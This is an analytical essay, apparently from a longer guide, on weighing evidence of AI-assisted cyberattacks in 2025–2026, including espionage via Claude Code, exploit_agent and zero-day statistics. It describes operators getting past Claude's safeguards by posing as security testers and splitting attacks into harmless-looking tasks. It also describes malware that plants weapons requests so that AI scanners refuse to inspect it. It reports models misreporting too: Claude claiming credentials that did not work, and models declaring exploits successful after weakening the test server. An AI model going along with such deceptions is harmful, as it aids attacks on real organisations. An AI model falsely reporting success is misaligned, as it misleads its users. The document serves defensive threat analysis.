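Evidence from victims can help. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, describes an attacker with "no demonstrated OT expertise" (OT, or operational technology, runs pumps, valves and other physical equipment). With AI's help, the attacker identified and pursued a route towards the utility's industrial systems within hours of getting into its office network. This doesn't prove that AI gave the attacker a new capability, because they may have had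 expertise they had never demonstrated. The case would be much stronger if an AI company found the matching account and saw that the user had to ask what an industrial controller was.

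## Judging a single reported attack

Account records can show a change across hundreds of users, but defenders often have to judge one dramatic report. Otto wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (16 November 2026) that Google believed it had found the first attack run entirely by AI, with no person involved. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, described the attack more narrowly in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), saying that the attackers had automated the search for a flaw, the writing of an exploit and the break-in. An intrusion usually has several more stages after the break-in.

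### Five questions

1. What shows that the attackers used AI? The best evidence is their own prompts, either in an AI company's records or on a server they forgot to secure. The style of their code is weaker evidence. Speed alone is weaker still, since the Morris worm spread across the internet overnight in 1988.
2. What did people still do? An analyst should go through the stages one by one and include the preparation. Someone who spent weeks building the software around a model did much of the work, even if they slept through the attack.
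3. What did the attack achieve? Attackers who try to get in, get in, or leave with what they came for have achieved very different things.
4. Could the attackers have done it otherwise? This is the counterfactual test, applied to this particular group.
5. Who else has confirmed it? Confirmation has to come from someone with separate evidence, such as a victim, a government agency or another security firm. Ten news articles about one company's report still amount to one source.

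According to SC Media, security professionals usually expect a claim of AI-run espionage by a state to be confirmed by technical traces that outsiders can analyse, statements from victims, a government's agreement about who was responsible, and checks by independent researchers. A first report that lacks these can still be true.

A strong answer to one question may be no help in answering the others. For example, an AI company's records can prove that attackers used its model, even if they could easily have done the same work by hand. Where nobody has published an answer, the analyst should write "unknown", because readers otherwise tend to infer one from the headline.

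### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations, and spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate.

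The evidence of AI use is strong, because Anthropic had the group's requests in its own records. At the busiest times there were thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. But the rate doesn't show who was making the decisions, since the operators' own software tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, which an ordinary program can do. Better evidence of autonomy is that Claude worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy.

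Two examples illustrate Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to keep. In both examples, the person accounted for at most one-seventh of the total time.

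However, time is a poor measure of how much the attacks depended on people. People chose the targets and approved moving from scanning to exploitation, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and taking the data. They also had to check Claude's work, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. If nobody had caught these errors, an attack could have stalled on a false result.

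The 80 to 90% figure also excludes preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but not fully autonomous.

The group targeted at least 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. The opening of CyberScoop's article wrongly reports that all of the targets were breached. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's fabrications may explain why so few attacks succeeded. That is possible, but nobody has published the success rate of a similar campaign run by people, so it is hard to say whether a handful out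 of 30 is low.

Outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that it included no indicators of compromise, meaning traces such as the attackers' internet addresses or files. Murray explains that other organisations need these to check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations protect themselves but does not let the public check the account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the output was. Anthropic's account only partly answers these questions. heise's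 *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant and from having a model that seems powerful. That is a reason to want outside evidence, but it does not show that the account is false.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees, and wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The objection therefore weakens the case that the attack was new, but not Anthropic's evidence that it happened. MITRE later added the campaign to its catalogue, but this adds little confirmation because the catalogue relies mainly on published reports.

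Whether the group gained a new capability depends heavily on who it was. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten. A state agency can probably find ten hackers, so it would have gained efficiency, while two criminals who couldn't afford to hire anyone would have gained a new capability. Klein based the attribution to China on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on the choice of targets. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though anyone could imitate that. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could have built something in-house, and suggested that they may have wanted to be noticed. If the attribution is right, the campaign was an existing kind of attack, carried out on many targets at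 once with much less human direction.

### The login bypass reported in May 2026

The first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI was a short script. It bypassed two-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The script worked on a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use the script together against many victims.

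Google had no prompts to examine and did not think the criminals had used its own Gemini models, so it relied on the script itself. The script had a lot of explanatory text, detailed help menus and the tidy layout of a programming textbook. It also included a made-up severity score for the flaw. Organisations normally give a flaw an official score after somebody reports it, and nobody had reported this one. From these clues, Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit.

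The clues are better evidence that AI wrote the script than that it found the flaw. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that a model wrote a script and that a person did. If such tidy explanations appear in 80% of scripts written by models and 10% of those written by people, finding them raises the probability that a model wrote this one from 50% to 89%. But a person could find a flaw by hand and then ask a model to write the script. If 80% of scripts have these explanations when AI found the flaw and 60% have them when a person did, the same clues raise the probability that AI found it only from 50% to 57%. (All these percentages are invented.)

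Google had a second reason to think that AI had found the flaw. The program was supposed to require a second proof, but the developer had written in an exception that contradicted this rule. Conventional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look mostly for crashes and mishandled input, whereas a language model can read the code and notice that it does not do what the developer intended. AI could plausibly have found this flaw, but so could an experienced human reviewer, so the type of flaw does not show which of them did.

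The exploit worked only for attackers who already had a valid username and password. This limited the possible damage, but the flaw could still cause harm because two-factor login exists to protect people whose passwords have been stolen. If 100,000 organisations used the tool and the criminals had passwords for 2% of them, they could have broken into 2,000 of them.

There are no reports that the criminals entered any victim's systems. Google told the vendor about the flaw and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The case therefore shows what the criminals had prepared but not what they could do to victims. It is also unknown whether they could have found or bought such an exploit without AI. Well-known criminal groups that plan a joint campaign may have the skill to find one or the money to buy one, so the most cautious reading is that AI saved them effort.

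Outsiders can check very little of this. SC Media noted that Google named neither the criminals nor the affected project. The vendor could verify that the flaw was real, but not that AI had found it.

### The theft built in six hours

In September 2026, Google reported that attackers had planned, built and carried out the theft of thousands of login details in less than six hours. Investigators from its security firm Mandiant traced the theft to a group that seemed to be after money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group built its system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents. The agents scanned for weak systems, solved problems as they arose and changed internet addresses without an operator.

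The instructions are stronger evidence of AI use than the style of a script, because they show what the attackers wanted the agents to do. It is less clear whether the attackers or the agents made the first break-in. ITPro first reports that the attackers used agents to enter an organisation's cloud system, but its fuller description, like SiliconANGLE's, has the attackers entering first and then deploying the agents there. If the second version is right, the six hours cover only the theft from other organisations, not the whole intrusion. People also had to supply the instructions, which the group had prepared in advance.

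The login details came from third parties as well as from the organisation whose cloud system the attackers had taken over. Google has not said what the attackers did with them. A stolen password may give access to a company's entire network, or to nothing if the account has been closed, so the number of stolen passwords is a poor measure of the harm.

Conventional software can also scan the internet and collect passwords. CyberInsider reports that Google considers the theft significant because of how fast and independently the agents used existing techniques. ITPro adds that attacks of this speed and scale usually come from larger groups with more resources. If the attackers were a small group that could not have hired more people, they may have gained a new capability. But nobody has published the group's size or what it had managed before.

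Google's Hultquist expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", but nobody has published evidence that defenders would have stopped a slower version of this one. The agents may have gained more from working through the first victim's cloud system than from their speed. Their traffic came from legitimate addresses, so it was harder to recognise as an attack, but human hackers can use the same tactic.

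The published evidence comes from Google and its investigators at Mandiant. Mandiant had access to the break-in, so its technical findings are more reliable than an outsider's guess, but they don't replace confirmation from the victims.

### What exploit_agent did by itself

In autumn 2026, Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It was connected to several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. It watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the old and new code to work out what the vendor had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a comment in a configuration file identifying the models' access keys as those for an "exploit_agent pilot". The files, keys and comments are good evidence that somebody had built such a system, though the word "pilot" suggests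 they were still testing it.

Otto reports a broad claim about this system and evidence for a narrower one. The article quotes Google as saying that attackers had, for the first time, automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. That description matches the three steps Vanderlee listed, but "discovery" here means finding a flaw that the vendor has already found and fixed, not a zero-day.

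The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, and one for removing web shells left by rival attackers. Google described these scripts separately from exploit_agent's automated work. Their presence does not show whether they were run by an agent, a person or an ordinary program that followed a fixed order. A person also had to set up the system, and the data on the server suggested that its operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. So the evidence supports the claim that the system ran unattended from a published fix to a break-in, but not that it ran unattended from choosing a victim to stealing data.

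Google's claim that this was a first needs similar care. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, points out that in September Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, and concludes that this had changed by November. According to CyberInsider, the September statement was narrower and concerned systems that find and exploit zero-days by themselves. exploit_agent works from published fixes, so it would not be an exception to that narrower statement, though it could still be the first system of its kind.

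The system probably did some damage, since stolen data was on the server and Vanderlee said the attackers had gained unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the result more cautiously as an "attempted break-in" that nobody directed step by step. The attackers could have taken some of the data with the other scripts, so its presence on the server does not establish how much the agent achieved.

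Skilled people could already turn a published fix into an exploit, so a skilled group would save time with exploit_agent and could watch more programs at once. A group without those skills might gain a new capability, but the operator's skills are unknown. Google wrote that the mechanics of the intrusions it described "remain the same".

The many articles about exploit_agent all go back to Google's investigation, but other organisations have confirmed similar activity. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a ready-made framework for AI agents, since at least August. The security firm GreyNoise tracked an attack on users of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Riley reports that the attack came four days after flaws in the program became public, hit hundreds of organisations and is believed to have relied on exploits written by language models. In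 one case, the attackers gained control of a whole network within minutes. This makes Google's account more plausible, but neither the FBI nor GreyNoise confirmed what exploit_agent did.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Espionage campaign | Login bypass | Six-hour theft | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of AI | Requests in Anthropic's records | Style of the script and type of flaw | Prompt and agents' instructions | Framework and model keys on a server |
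| What people did | Built the framework, chose targets, checked results, approved major steps | Planned the campaign; otherwise unknown | Supplied instructions and probably broke into the first system | Set up the system; role after the break-in unknown |
| What it achieved | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | No known victim | Thousands of stolen login details | Unauthorised access; the agent's share of the stolen data is unknown |
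| Possible otherwise? | Probably, with about ten people | Unknown for these criminals | Probably for a larger group; unknown for this one | Yes for skilled people; unknown for this operator |
| Separate public confirmation | Very little | None that AI was involved | None | None for this system, some for similar attacks |
| Kind of change | Less human direction, more targets | None shown in an attack; perhaps faster preparation | Faster, with less human direction | No human direction from fix to break-in; probably faster |

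None of the four cases establishes an attack that nobody could have carried out before. They are much less informative about whether unskilled people did an expert's work, because nobody has published enough about the attackers. Reports of single attacks tend to describe the methods in detail but include little about the people, who may be unknown or whose identity investigators may want to keep secret. To find a capability that is new to one group, an analyst would ideally have a record of what the group failed to do before. A gang that failed three times to move through a hospital's network and then succeeded with an agent would be better evidence than another impressive attack by unknown attackers.

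### When the victim owns the AI

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and found that the attackers had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools.

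In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft still counts as AI misuse, but it is poor evidence that attackers have become better at working with AI. It shows that a company can give attackers a new way in by letting an AI tool act inside its systems.

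An enormous loss is also weak evidence of what AI contributed. An analyst would have to know whether the hackers could have reached the money by hijacking an ordinary program or an employee's account instead, in which case the AI tool was one of several possible routes. The attack depended on the tool if it had powers that no other program or person at Binance had.

### Signs that an agent carried out an attack

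Investigators who have no prompts can look for several signs on a victim's machines, none of which is reliable by itself.

The easiest sign to find is text that a model has written into the code. Google examined CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, and found comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. The attackers had probably asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious part, and the model had labelled it. Another program, LONGSTREAM, checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Attackers can delete comments and remove repetition, so such evidence will probably become rarer. It also shows only that a model helped write the program, not who directed the attack.

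Malware that queries a model while it runs leaves better evidence. The Android malware PROMPTSPY sends a description of what is on the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which returns where to tap or swipe. Investigators can read part of the prompt in the malware's code and may see the phone contacting Google. But attackers can avoid a commercial service by running an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE reports that a group with suspected links to China appears to have run such models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

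Agents also need instructions and somewhere to keep notes. Google found files for both on an exposed server that hosted a reconnaissance system called Recon, which could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Such files can show what a person asked for and what the agent did on its own. They are weaker evidence when found on a victim's computer, because many companies' own programmers use AI agents that create similar files. One criminal group also hides a password-stealing program in folders that AI coding tools normally create. Investigators therefore have to establish whose agent left the files before using them as evidence about the attacker.

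An agent's behaviour may be harder to disguise than its files. An intruder who repeatedly responds sensibly to unfamiliar errors within two seconds is probably using an agent, because a person would need longer to read and think, and an ordinary program can react that fast only to situations its author foresaw. Defenders could test for this with a decoy system that produces unusual errors, though the test would not show who chose the target or whether someone was supervising the agent.

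Attackers can hide this sign by making the agent wait between actions, but this loses some of the speed that made the agent useful. They may accept the slower pace if they want to stay in a network for months. Google expects agent-run attacks to become stealthier as models and frameworks improve, so defenders who look only for noisy, rapid intrusions will catch a shrinking share of them.

Some attackers might also want to fake the use of AI to seem more advanced, frighten a victim into paying or lead investigators towards somebody else. A gang could add a chatbot's typical comments to its code or leave an agent's instruction file on a server. Language is especially easy to fake. Google's evidence that exploit_agent's operators spoke Russian comes from comments in the code, and a model can write comments in any language. One comment told the user to enter the keys in the file and "not in the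 chat", which sounds like an AI assistant addressing the person who asked for the program. If so, the comment probably shows what language that person used with the assistant, but not where they came from.

Attackers can also interfere with investigators' tools. SiliconANGLE describes malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably meant to make an AI security scanner refuse to examine the file. An investigator who relied on that scanner alone could miss the malicious code.

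Hiding the use of AI is usually easier than faking it convincingly. Deleting comments is easy, but a convincing fake requires inventing an agent's notes, commands and errors that match the victim's records. Most thieves and spies also gain little from the extra attention that appearing to use AI would bring. Several matching signs are therefore fairly good evidence that an agent took part, but their absence is weak evidence that none did.

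## Reading the statistics on flaws and exploits

A report on one attack seldom shows whether attackers in general can do more than before, but counts over many months might. The table lists four measurements that could reveal a change and how each kind of change would affect them.

| Measurement | Recent figures | An efficiency gain predicts | A new capability predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited zero-days per month | About eight in 2025, 11 in 2026, 22 in August 2026 | More zero-days from groups that already used them | Zero-days used by groups that had relied on published flaws |
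| Time from fix to working exploit | Four days to a mass attack on PaperCut users | Faster exploits for flaws that attackers would have exploited anyway | Exploits for flaws that used to be too hard for that group, or for anyone |
| Time from entry to control of a network | Minutes in one PaperCut break-in | Faster takeovers of poorly watched networks | Takeovers of networks whose staff used to stop intruders in time |
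| Mix of victims and attackers | Nearly half of the hacked PaperCut servers had ties to education | More victims of the usual kinds | Kinds of victim or attacker that used to be absent |

An efficiency gain and a new capability would both push the first three numbers in the same direction. An analyst can therefore learn more from which groups, flaws and networks account for the rise than from the total.

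### Who counts exploited zero-days

The monthly zero-day figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. In its review of 2025, the group defined a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix was publicly available. It combined its own investigations with outside reports it considered reliable. The series includes only the zero-days noticed so far, and the group warned that the numbers may change as people discover past attacks.

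The number of newly published flaws is a much worse guide to attacks. It doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws published in that period, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Other organisations report a different trend. Cyber Daily quotes Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 as saying that disclosures of high-severity flaws had doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, while confirmed exploitation "dropped slightly" to 40 flaws. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 flaws that companies should fix first, 14% fewer than in July, although Google's count peaked in August. These counts can all be correct. Recorded Future's list covers urgent flaws of every kind,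 so its total could fall even if zero-days rose. Still, a jump in only one organisation's count could result from how that organisation counts.

### How unusual was August?

If nothing had changed, how often would a month with 22 zero-days turn up by luck? The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. For an average of 11 a month, the probability of exactly *k* zero-days is

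P(k) = e^(−11) × 11^k / k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. This gives about 12% for a month with 11 zero-days and 0.12% for a month with 22. A month with 23 or 30 would have been at least as striking, so the analyst adds up the probabilities of 22 and every higher number. The total is 0.225%, or about one month in 444.

That figure is the chance for a month picked in advance. People noticed August because its count was high, and they would have noticed a count of 22 in March too, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the eight months reaches 22. That chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00225)^8, or about 1.8%.

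The formula also assumes that zero-days turn up independently, but they often come in clusters. The attackers who hit PaperCut in August combined two flaws, so a single method of attack can add two to the count. If zero-days always came in pairs, a month with 22 would have 11 pairs, compared with an average of 5.5. The chance of 11 or more pairs is 2.5% for a given month and about 18% for at least one month in eight. Real zero-days don't always come in pairs, but this illustration shows how much clustering can weaken an impressive result.

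It is also unclear whether the average of 11 zero-days a month includes August. Otto describes it as the rate earlier in 2026, before August, while Markovic gives it as the average for 2026. If it does include August, the eight months had about 88 zero-days. Subtracting August's 22 leaves 66 for the first seven months, or about 9.4 a month, which makes August look more unusual.

| Assumption | Chance of 22 or more in a given month | Chance in at least one of eight months |
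|---|---|---|
| Average of 11, independent | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Average of 11, always in pairs | 2.5% | 18% |
| Average of 9.4, independent | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Average of 9.4, always in pairs | 0.9% | 7% |

Google's other figures favour the lower average. Exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.6 a month in 2025 to 17.6 in 2026, an increase of seven, and Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth came from n-days. If zero-days rose from eight to 11, they account for three of the seven and n-days for four. But if the 11 leaves out August, the average for all eight months is 12.4, and zero-days would account for most of the growth. (This assumes that both sets of figures cover the same flaws.)

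Using the lower average, nearly all the evidence that zero-days increased in 2026 also comes from August. At the 2025 rate, the first seven months would have had about 56 zero-days, and chance alone would usually put the count between 41 and 71. The actual count was 66, which is within that range.

These percentages show how often a month like August would occur if nothing had changed. They are not the probability that August was a fluke, which also depends on how likely a change was in the first place. More months of data would help more than a better formula. If September and October also had 22 zero-days each, the three months would total 66 against an expected 33. A total that high would occur only about 0.02% of the time by chance, even if zero-days always came in pairs.

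### What a real jump leaves open

Even if further months confirm the rise, it could have at least four causes, and attackers' use of AI to find or exploit flaws is only one of them.

The buyers and sellers of zero-days change for reasons unrelated to AI, and these changes can affect the count. For example, it may rise if companies that sell spyware win more customers. A summary of 2025 data on longform.social reports that these companies had overtaken traditional state hackers in the number of zero-days Google could attribute. A breakdown by type of attacker would help reveal such changes, though it covers only the cases that investigators can attribute.

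Better detection can raise the count of exploited zero-days even when the number of attacks stays the same. If attackers exploit 30 zero-days every month and defenders notice 11 of them, doubling the share that defenders notice raises the count to 22. An analyst can check for this by looking at when each attack began. Better detection should turn up more attacks that had been going on for months, while a real surge should consist mostly of recent ones.

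Defenders' use of AI can affect these statistics. Anthropic says its Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Once defenders know about a flaw, they can search old records for signs that someone used it, and they may find a zero-day attack that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Attackers with a secret exploit also have a reason to use it before a defender's model finds the same flaw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, says part of the rise in published flaws may come from greater interest in looking for them. Such counts also change after they are first reported. Later revisions to Epoch's figures raised the highest monthly number of serious flaws before Mythos from roughly 440 to 490.

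Defenders' discoveries can help attackers more directly. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the public announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were doing so. Defenders had used AI to find the flaw, but the attackers may have written their exploits by hand.

Google attributed the 2026 rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", The Record reported in September. Google thought attackers might be using AI to study fixes and published exploit code, but it did not present this as a measured cause.

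Even if AI did cause a rise in zero-days, the attackers might only have become more efficient, as when a state unit that used to find one a month now finds two. A stronger sign of new capability would be zero-days used by groups that never had any. Ransomware gangs in general no longer fit that description. The same summary cites data from the security company VulnCheck on 39 flaws linked to ransomware attacks in 2025, and attackers had exploited more than half of them as zero-days. An analyst would need to identify a particular gang that had always relied on published flaws, and rule out that it bought the new exploit.

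### PaperCut and the race to use a fix

The time from fix to exploit seems easier to interpret because a company can compare it directly with the time it takes to install updates. The PaperCut attacks of August and September 2026 are the most detailed recent example.

PaperCut released an emergency fix for its printing software at the end of August, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day*). Security researchers, including some at the firm Huntress, then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. The mass attack that GreyNoise tracked came four days after disclosure. It reached 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, and broke into some in under 30 seconds (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*).

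A company that installs every fix within 30 days could have been exposed to this attack for 26 days. But attackers were sometimes this fast before language models. Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, recalls that they began exploiting several famous flaws, such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, on a large scale as soon as the news broke. Those flaws were very easy to exploit. To credit AI with a new capability in the PaperCut case, an analyst would have to show that without AI, these attackers could not have exploited the PaperCut flaws, or could not have done so before most victims had installed the fix.

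The average time from fix to exploit can come out too short for recent flaws, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. If attackers exploit half of all flaws ten days after the fix and the other half after 200 days, an analyst who looks at last year's flaws sees both halves and gets an average of 105 days. An analyst who looks at flaws fixed a month ago sees only the fast half and gets ten days. Attackers seem to have become ten times faster when nothing has changed. The analyst can avoid this error by measuring the share of each month's flaws that attackers exploited within, say, 14 days, and leaving out any month that ended less than 14 days ago.

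Zero-days cause another problem because attackers exploit them before a fix exists. An analyst who records PaperCut's time to exploitation as negative is describing the attackers who exploited an unknown flaw, while one who records it as four days is describing a later group who had the fix and the news coverage to work from.

Riley reports the time from entry to control only for an extreme case in the PaperCut campaign, a network that attackers took over within minutes. The fastest case in a large campaign will usually be very fast, because among 395 organisations some are bound to have weak defences. The median would be more informative, especially if an analyst calculated it separately for networks with and without staff watching at night. A fall from two hours to ten minutes probably changes little for victims with unwatched networks, but in watched networks it could mean that intruders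 now finish before anyone can respond.

A sector's share of the victims also needs to be compared with its share of all servers running the software. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that nearly half of the servers had ties to educational organisations, which may only reflect who uses PaperCut. If schools run 45% of all PaperCut servers on the internet, the attackers apparently took whatever they found. A share of only 10% would mean that the attackers chose schools or that schools were slower to install the fix.

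### Hundreds of exploits that didn't work

On 21 October 2026, fixes came out for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run code on a server. PHP is a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use. A day later, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about a million on a fixed one.

Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Taylor explains that a model can mislead its user by reporting success and showing a convincing record of the attack after adding a serious weakness to the test server. Ordinary servers don't have that weakness, so the exploit fails on a standard installation. In real use, many attempts failed because code was placed at random locations in memory.

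Skilled people could get past that defence. VulnCheck developed a way to do it, but its head of exploit development, Spencer McIntyre, called the work "far from trivial" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). The security company Trail of Bits also had a working exploit but did not publish it. So in October 2026, an amateur using a model apparently could not exploit a difficult flaw within a few days. PaperCut shows that this can be different for other flaws, so a single figure for "AI exploit speed" would hide the most important difference between them.

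The broken exploits made the attacks very hard to count. The following figures describe the situation on 26 October and all come from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

| What an analyst might count | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to one research lab's decoys that tried to exploit the flaws | More than 50,000 |
| Internet addresses that sent them | More than 600 |
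| Addresses that had moved from probing to sending code | 171 |
| Successful takeovers of another researcher's decoy server | 35 |
| Publicly known break-ins at real organisations | None |

All of these could appear in a headline as "exploitation". The 35 takeovers prove that somebody had a working exploit, but the researcher had deliberately made the server easy to attack. Experienced firms also made mistakes. Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the claim, and Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

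*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Under Google's definition, the flaws count as zero-days if those attempts succeeded. If the attempts failed, the two flaws would add to October's total only in counts that include attempts.

A rise in published exploits can overstate the rise in genuine ones. VulnCheck, which checks exploit code by hand, had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, against about 20,000 in all of 2025. At that pace, the yearly volume would rise by roughly 40%. But the share VulnCheck accepts from the code-sharing site GitHub fell from around 51% to about 45%, according to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026). If the volume from GitHub grew as fast as the total, the number of genuine exploits there would rise by only about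 24%. Many commercial products that rate the danger of a flaw count GitHub exploits without checking them, according to Peterson, so their ratings may rise simply because people are publishing more junk.

Counts of public exploits can also understate how many exploits attackers have. About a third of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 had no public or commercial exploit code by January 2026, which suggests that the gangs wrote their own and kept it secret. Both a rise in published exploits and a lack of them are therefore weak evidence of what attackers can do.

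### Combining the measurements in a risk model

Zero-day counts, exploit times and test scores are hard to weigh against one another by eye. Risk models force analysts to write down how each one affects the expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates four factors, which multiply to give the expected damage in a year:

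expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI brings in 20 more gangs and raises the attempts per gang to 30, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $250,000, the total rises to $72 million, or 3.6 times as much. No single factor doubled, so an analyst who tracked only one would have seen a much smaller increase.

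The model's numbers come from three sources. The researchers based the figures for attacks without AI on threat-intelligence data and past cases, and an expert reviewed each scenario. They measured the ability of AI models by their scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. No data show how a given score changes the number of gangs or their success rate, so the researchers relied on estimates. Nine security experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models role-playing as experts made them for the other scenarios.

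Each expert gave a range instead of a single number. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value from every range and calculated the harm, producing a spread of possible harms. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models often gave lower estimates of uplift than the humans did, with less uncertainty. This is a reason for caution because eight of the nine scenarios had no human panel to compare the models with.

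The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for setting thresholds because they can combine very different kinds of evidence and update the result when new evidence arrives. The paper gives phishing as a worked example.

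Suppose that before seeing August's zero-day count, an analyst puts a 20% probability on attackers having begun to find many more zero-days with AI, 20% on detection having improved sharply, and 60% on nothing having changed. Either change would give a 50% chance of a month like August somewhere in the eight months. If nothing has changed and zero-days are independent, the chance is 1.8%, as calculated above. The count should then raise the analyst's belief in the AI explanation from 20% to 47%, or only to 32% if zero-days come in pairs. It can't go much above 47%, because better detection explains the count equally well. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs a measurement that they affect differently, such as how long the attacks had been going on before anyone noticed.

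A network does not correct bad inputs. An analyst who entered the 50,000 PHP requests as attempts and assumed a 1% success rate would predict 500 break-ins, though none were publicly known. A model also covers only the scenarios its makers thought of, so it could miss a new kind of attack. The researchers behind the nine scenarios advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures so that experts who disagree about the risk can find which estimate they disagree on.

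## Interpreting a report that finds no new capability

Risk models rely partly on other people's conclusions. For years, the usual conclusion about AI misuse was that it didn't let attackers do anything new. On 8 September 2026, Google announced that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Ten weeks later, it reported exploit_agent, which went from a published fix to a break-in without human help. Either the September statement was wrong, or it accurately described what Google had seen and readers mistook it for a description of what attackers could do.

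### What the standard phrases mean

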